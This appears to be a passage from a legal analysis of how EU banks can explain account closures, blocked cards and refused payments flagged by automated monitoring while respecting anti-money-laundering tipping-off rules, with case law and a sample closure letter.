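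Other people's data may be the harder problem for a bank. If a graph network flagged a customer because of payments between accounts two steps away, the bank could tell the customer that onward payments by recipients had influenced the score. It could then show the judge the names and amounts.

Under this arrangement, a judge may miss an innocent explanation because the customer has not seen the evidence. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, the EU directive on trade secrets lets courts restrict who sees confidential documents, but at least one person from each side must have access, along with the lawyers. The directive does not govern disputes over closed accounts, but a court could use the same idea and let the customer's lawyer see an alert threshold on condition that it stays confidential.

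### Refused payments and blocked cards

Payment law gives less detail but works faster. Suppose a bank blocks a card after someone tries to spend €640 in Lisbon an hour after the owner used it in Vienna. A useful message would be:

> We blocked your card at 14:10 because someone tried to spend €640 in Lisbon, an hour after a purchase in Vienna. If this was you, you can confirm it in the app and we will unblock the card.

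This gives the customer the reason and a way to correct a mistake. The security exception might allow the bank to withhold the signs of malware it detected or the device features that raised suspicion. The exception seems unlikely to cover the Lisbon purchase itself, because whoever attempted it already knows about it.

When a bank refuses a payment, the words "if possible" sometimes allow it to omit the reasons, for example when an outside provider returned only a code. But a bank should not rely on those words merely because its own software stores a score without reasons. The duty to explain how to correct factual mistakes would mean little if banks could avoid it by keeping poor records. If the bank stopped the payment on suspicion of laundering, the tipping-off ban may prevent it from giving the reason, but it can normally still tell the customer that the payment was not made.

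The new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules, but it does not yet apply. The Council adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to *Ue*, a report from the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor that day, its measures will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication. *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, gave 27 months for the rules on checking payees' names, so banks should take the dates from the published text.

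The duty to give reasons will probably change little. The April 2024 version in Better Regulation's *Article 65 Refusal of payment orders* keeps essentially the same requirements for refused payments. A refusal will be easy to explain when the payee's name does not match the account identifier. In that case, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the provider will have to refuse the payment and inform the payer.

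### What the tipping-off ban covers

The text of the ban in Springlex's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) is broader than its usual description. Once the AMLR applies, a firm may not tell the customer or a third party that:

- it is assessing, or has assessed, transactions for suspicion under Article 69;
- it is sending, will send or has sent information to the FIU;
- someone is carrying out, or may carry out, an analysis of money laundering or terrorist financing.

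The ban therefore affects customers whom the bank never reported. The bank would disclose its assessment even if it wrote to tell the man that it had checked his payments for laundering, found nothing suspicious and made no report.

The exceptions cover disclosures to the FIU, anti-money-laundering supervisors, investigators and prosecutors, and some exchanges between firms. They do not expressly mention civil courts or data protection authorities. This is awkward because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires firms to send protected information to those bodies when a customer asks for an explanation.

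Under Recital 157 of the European Union's regulation, the law may restrict customers' access to information about a suspicion report. Customers can still ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed their data lawfully, and they can go to court. The authority can tell them that it has made all the necessary checks, and whether the processing was lawful. These remedies would be of little use if the bank could not show its file to the authority or the judge, so there is a good argument that the ban allows it to. Until a court confirms this, a bank should ask the judge for confidential treatment before filing anything that mentions a report.

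The authority's check is also a limited substitute for giving the customer reasons, because a bank can lawfully process accurate data and still draw the wrong conclusion. A finding that the processing was lawful does not reopen a closed account.

A suspicion report does not justify refusing a customer's whole request for data. In the United Kingdom, where EU law no longer applies, guidance from an industry steering group (JMLSG, 2026) requires firms to judge each access request individually and consider whether disclosing a suspicion report would be likely to prejudice an investigation. The EU recital leaves less room for case-by-case judgment about information related to a report, but it also states that access rights apply to personal data processed under the regulation. The customer should at least receive ordinary data, such as contact details, payments and documents he supplied.

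### Closing an account after making a report

A bank that has reported a suspicion about a customer and is also closing his account can start by asking whether it would have closed the account without the suspicion. Suppose the customer never answered two requests for proof of where his cash came from, and the bank closes every account in that position. The missing proof is then a real reason for the closure, and the customer already knows about the requests, so the bank can state that reason in full without mentioning a report.

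Sometimes suspicion is the bank's only reason for ending the relationship. A true and complete explanation would then reveal that the bank had checked the customer's payments for suspicious activity. The bank can still name the contract term that allows it to end the relationship, give the closing date and explain how to complain. It should not invent another reason, such as a change in its product range, because the customer might waste months disputing something that played no part in the decision.

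This distinction also helps interpret the exception in the EU's Article 76(5), which can be read narrowly or widely. If suspicion is the only reason, the customer gets almost no explanation under either reading. If there is a separate reason, the wide reading would let the bank withhold something it could safely disclose. The narrow reading is therefore more sensible, though no court has yet had to choose between them.

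The table gives some sentences that a bank might consider for the man's letter. It assumes that each statement is true.

| Sentence | Can the bank use it? |
|---|---|
| "You paid in €14,200 in cash between 9 and 20 March." | Yes, he knows this already |
| "We asked for proof of the source of the cash and have not received any." | Yes, if this was a real reason for the closure |
| "We found out that you never owned the car you say you sold." | Risky after a report, because it reveals what the bank investigated |
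| "Our software gave you a high score for money laundering." | No, it reveals the analysis |
| "We have not reported you to the authorities." | No, it reveals the assessment, and its absence from other letters would suggest a report |
| "The law may prevent us from giving further details." | Only if the bank uses it regardless of whether there is a report |

The last sentence shows that a pattern across letters can tip customers off even when no single letter does. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts after reviewing them and has reported 400 of the customers. If only those 400 receive the sentence, every customer who receives it can be certain of having been reported. If the bank also sends it to 100 of the others, the chance that a recipient has been reported is still 80%. If the bank sends it to all 1,000, the chance is 40%, the same as for any customer whose account it closes.

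A bank could achieve the same secrecy by giving nobody any reasons, but then 600 customers it had not reported would lose their explanations. It is better to put the standard sentence in every letter and add any separate reasons the bank can honestly give. Some customers will still receive shorter letters than others, so the bank should check whether the short letters go almost entirely to people it has reported.

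The timing of a letter can also tip off a customer. If a closure notice arrives the day after an unusual transfer, a launderer may guess why and move the remaining money. The bank can ask the FIU whether closing the account immediately would harm the FIU's work.

### A customer who asked bunq for the reasons

The most relevant national case so far concerns an account that a bank temporarily blocked. A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case* describes a judgment of The Hague District Court from 9 September 2024. A transaction had triggered an alert at bunq, which asked the customer to prove the source of his income. The bank blocked his account before the deadline it had given him, then unblocked it the day he sent the documents.

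The customer asked for his personal data, the reasons for the investigation and the logic of the system. bunq gave him a good deal of data, including his risk score and the public websites it had consulted about him, and told him that its monitoring system had flagged a payment. It refused to explain how the system worked, arguing that this would help criminals avoid it and would reveal trade secrets.

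The court sided with bunq for two reasons. First, the software had flagged the payment, but employees had decided what to do about it, so there was no automated decision whose logic bunq had to explain. Second, Dutch law allowed bunq to restrict access to prevent crime, and the court gave this more weight than the customer's interest in knowing why bunq had investigated him. The court added that he had received some explanation, since he knew that a payment was the cause and could see all his payments.

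The judgment protects banks less than it seems to. This customer quickly got his account back, and a court might weigh the interests differently for someone who had lost an account permanently. The point about employees will also matter less once Article 76(5) applies, because it gives customers a right to an explanation even when a person takes the final decision. But that right is to an explanation of the bank's decision, which may require less than the full logic of the monitoring system that this customer wanted.

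### Is a generic letter an explanation?

Many closure letters say little more than this:

> We regularly review our customer relationships. Following a review, we have decided to close your account. We are unable to provide further details.

If software in effect made the decision, this letter fails the test in Dun & Bradstreet. It is concise, but the customer can't tell which personal data the bank used, how the data led to the closure or what there is to contest. It also gives less information than bunq gave its customer, and the Dutch court relied on what bunq had told the customer when it ruled for bunq.

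From July 2027, the letter would also fall short under Article 76(5) if the closure resulted from a process involving AI and was unrelated to a suspicion report, because the letter does not explain the decision. The customer may have the right to challenge the closure, but without knowing the reason, he can only tell the bank that he disagrees.

If the suspicion behind a report was the bank's only reason for its decision, a letter of this kind may be all it can lawfully send. The letter should still explain how to complain and how to contact the data protection authority, because those routes matter most to a customer who has been given no reasons.

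### Would better reasons help criminals?

The argument for secrecy is strongest for exact thresholds and features. If a bank told customers that it flags cash deposits totalling more than €8,000 in 14 days, launderers would deposit €7,900. They could also pass such details on, so one letter explaining an alert might weaken the controls on thousands of accounts. The bank would have to change its model, while an honest customer would have gained little from knowing the figure.

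The argument for withholding an explanation is weaker when the explanation would describe the customer's own behaviour only in general terms. Launderers already know that cash followed by a foreign transfer looks suspicious, because authorities publish such patterns. They can also learn from how banks react, even without an explanation. If a bank always reacted when a cash deposit exceeded a single threshold between €0 and €10,000, a launderer could halve the possible range with each deposit and find the threshold to within about €10 after ten deposits. Real systems are harder to probe because they combine many features and may react weeks later. Naming the decisive feature would make probing easier, so a bank has good reason to withhold it when it is not obvious.

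Secrecy harms honest customers when the bank has made a mistake that only they can spot. The man may have a contract for the sale of his car, but he won't know to send it unless the bank tells him that the cash was the problem. Pavlidis and colleagues describe another kind of case, in which a banking group uses a system in one country to analyse a lawful payment in another. The system rates the customer as risky because of his contacts or location, the rating spreads within the group, and a bank elsewhere restricts his account. He may find no single decision to challenge, and the bank that restricted the account may not know where the rating came from.

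Secrecy can also harm the bank's next model, because a mistaken account closure that nobody corrects may become a label in its training data.

Honest customers and criminals mostly want different information, so these interests conflict less than the usual debate suggests. Customers need to know which facts the bank relied on, what evidence is missing and how to reply. Criminals benefit more from knowing the thresholds, weights and less obvious features. A bank can usually tell customers what they need to know and disclose the rest only to a court. The conflict remains when the bank's main reason is itself a well-hidden signal, or when its only reason is a suspicion it has reported.

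### Why courts need reasons

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing when someone's rights under EU law are at stake. A remedy is effective only if the customer can tell whether going to court is worthwhile and the judge can find out why the bank acted. Equality of arms, part of the right to a fair hearing, means that neither side should face a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. In a dispute over an alert, the bank has the model, the score and the analyst's notes, while the customer may have only a letter saying the account has been closed.

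In June 2022, the Court of Justice dealt with a similar imbalance in Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the screening of air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The EU directive on such screening required authorities to use criteria set in advance. The Court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human intervention or review. It also noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 proved to be false matches after human review.

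The Court warned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. This could deprive people of an effective remedy, particularly if they wanted to argue that the result was discriminatory. Górski cites the judgment as recognition that people may face decisions whose reasoning nobody can trace.

The judgment does not forbid banks from using machine learning. It interpreted a directive about public authorities, and the AMLR expressly allows decisions from processes involving AI. Many monitoring models also stay fixed until staff approve an update, so they do not change their own criteria. The warning about opacity is still relevant, because a fixed model can be as hard to understand as one that changes its own criteria.

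The Court's rules on what must be disclosed at each stage are more useful for banks. Before going to court, a flagged passenger did not need to see the criteria, but had to be able to understand how they worked well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case reached court, the judge and, except where state security was at risk, the passenger had to be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program worked.

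A bank could prepare for a dispute in the same way. Its letter would give the customer the main facts and reasons, and it could show the judge the alert record and faithfulness tests it already keeps for its supervisor. The analyst should write the note before the closure, because reasons written after the customer sued are much weaker evidence of why the bank acted.

### Does the law need an explanation or a justification?

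Górski argues that technical explanations address how a decision was reached, when the question is how it is justified. The argument concerns credit scoring, but it applies equally well to closed accounts. The parties to a court case expect the judge to give facts, legal rules and an argument connecting them, not to describe the neural activity or mood that preceded the verdict. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify a decision simply by citing its model's output.

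A justification for closing the man's account would therefore set out his deposits, the bank's requests for proof, his reply and the rule that the bank applied. A list of SHAP values would not replace any of this. Górski also reports that lawyers who saw the output of common explanation methods were unsure how to interpret it. If customers receive such output, the bank may formally comply with the law without giving them information they can use.

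This is convincing as a guide to writing letters, but as a theory of what the law requires it needs a qualification, because a good justification can hide the real cause of a decision. Suppose a model flagged customers partly because of their nationality, and analysts closed accounts only where documents were missing. Every closure might have a sound justification, but customers of other nationalities with missing documents would have kept their accounts because nobody had asked them for any. An investigator could detect the discrimination only by examining the model or comparing how often it flagged customers of each nationality.

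The analogy with judges has the same weakness. Written reasons let an appeal court check whether a verdict is defensible, but they don't show whether prejudice influenced it. A bank can at least rerun a case through its model with a different nationality and see whether the score changes, and it would be strange to skip this test because it can't be run on a judge.

Despite the paper's title, Górski argues for a broad right to both justifications and technical explanations, and acknowledges that a technical explanation can give people evidence for a lawsuit by revealing that a model discriminates by age. Dun & Bradstreet supports this view, since a company has to describe the principles it actually applied and not merely others that would have justified the same result. In most cases, the customer should receive a justification first. The technical explanation becomes important when the customer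 alleges discrimination, disputes the data or doubts that the stated reason was the real one.

### A letter for the man with the new account

Suppose the AMLR already applies. The bank asked the man on 30 March where his cash had come from. He replied that he had sold a car but sent no documents, even after a reminder. The analyst found nothing that amounted to a suspicion, so the bank made no report. It still could not establish the source of the money, and it decided to close the account. It could write:

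> Dear Mr K.,
>
> We plan to close your account on 12 July because we have not been able to establish where the cash you paid in came from.
>
> When you opened the account on 2 March, you told us to expect a salary of about €2,400 a month and no cash. From 9 to 20 March you paid in €14,200 in cash. On 23 March you sent €13,500 to someone abroad whom you had not paid from this account before. You told us that the cash came from selling a car, but we have not received any proof of the sale.
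>
> An automated system selected your account for review, mainly because it was new and you had paid in cash and then sent money abroad. The system did not decide to close it. One of our employees did, after reading your file and your reply.
>
> If you send us the sales contract or other proof of the sale by 12 June, an employee who was not involved in this decision will review it. Please also tell us if any of the facts above are wrong. We cannot promise to keep the account open, but proof of the sale would answer our main question.
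>
> You can ask us for a copy of your personal data. You can also complain to us, to the financial ombudsman or to the data protection authority, or go to court. Their contact details are enclosed. The law may prevent us from giving further details about our checks.
>
> Yours sincerely,

The bank leaves the model's score and threshold out of the letter because neither would help the man show where the money came from. The letter's counterfactual is about the evidence he could provide rather than his behaviour, because telling him that a smaller transfer would have avoided the review would have taught him how to avoid the next one. Asking for a sales contract gives an honest seller a way to respond, though the bank will need to check that the contract is genuine.

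The letter's third paragraph is the most debatable. It lists the facts that affected the system's output and states that an employee made the decision, as the right to an explanation seems to require. It does not mention laundering or suspicion, but a cautious lawyer might worry that the man could infer an assessment from the word "review". Firms have to monitor all customers and keep their information up to date, so a review does not by itself reveal a suspicion. If the bank disagrees, it could shorten the paragraph in all such letters, whether or not it has reported a suspicion.

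Before using the letter template, the bank could show it to a few people who know nothing about the case and ask them why the account is closing, what the customer could send and where he could complain. If several answer that he is suspected of a crime, the bank should rewrite the template.
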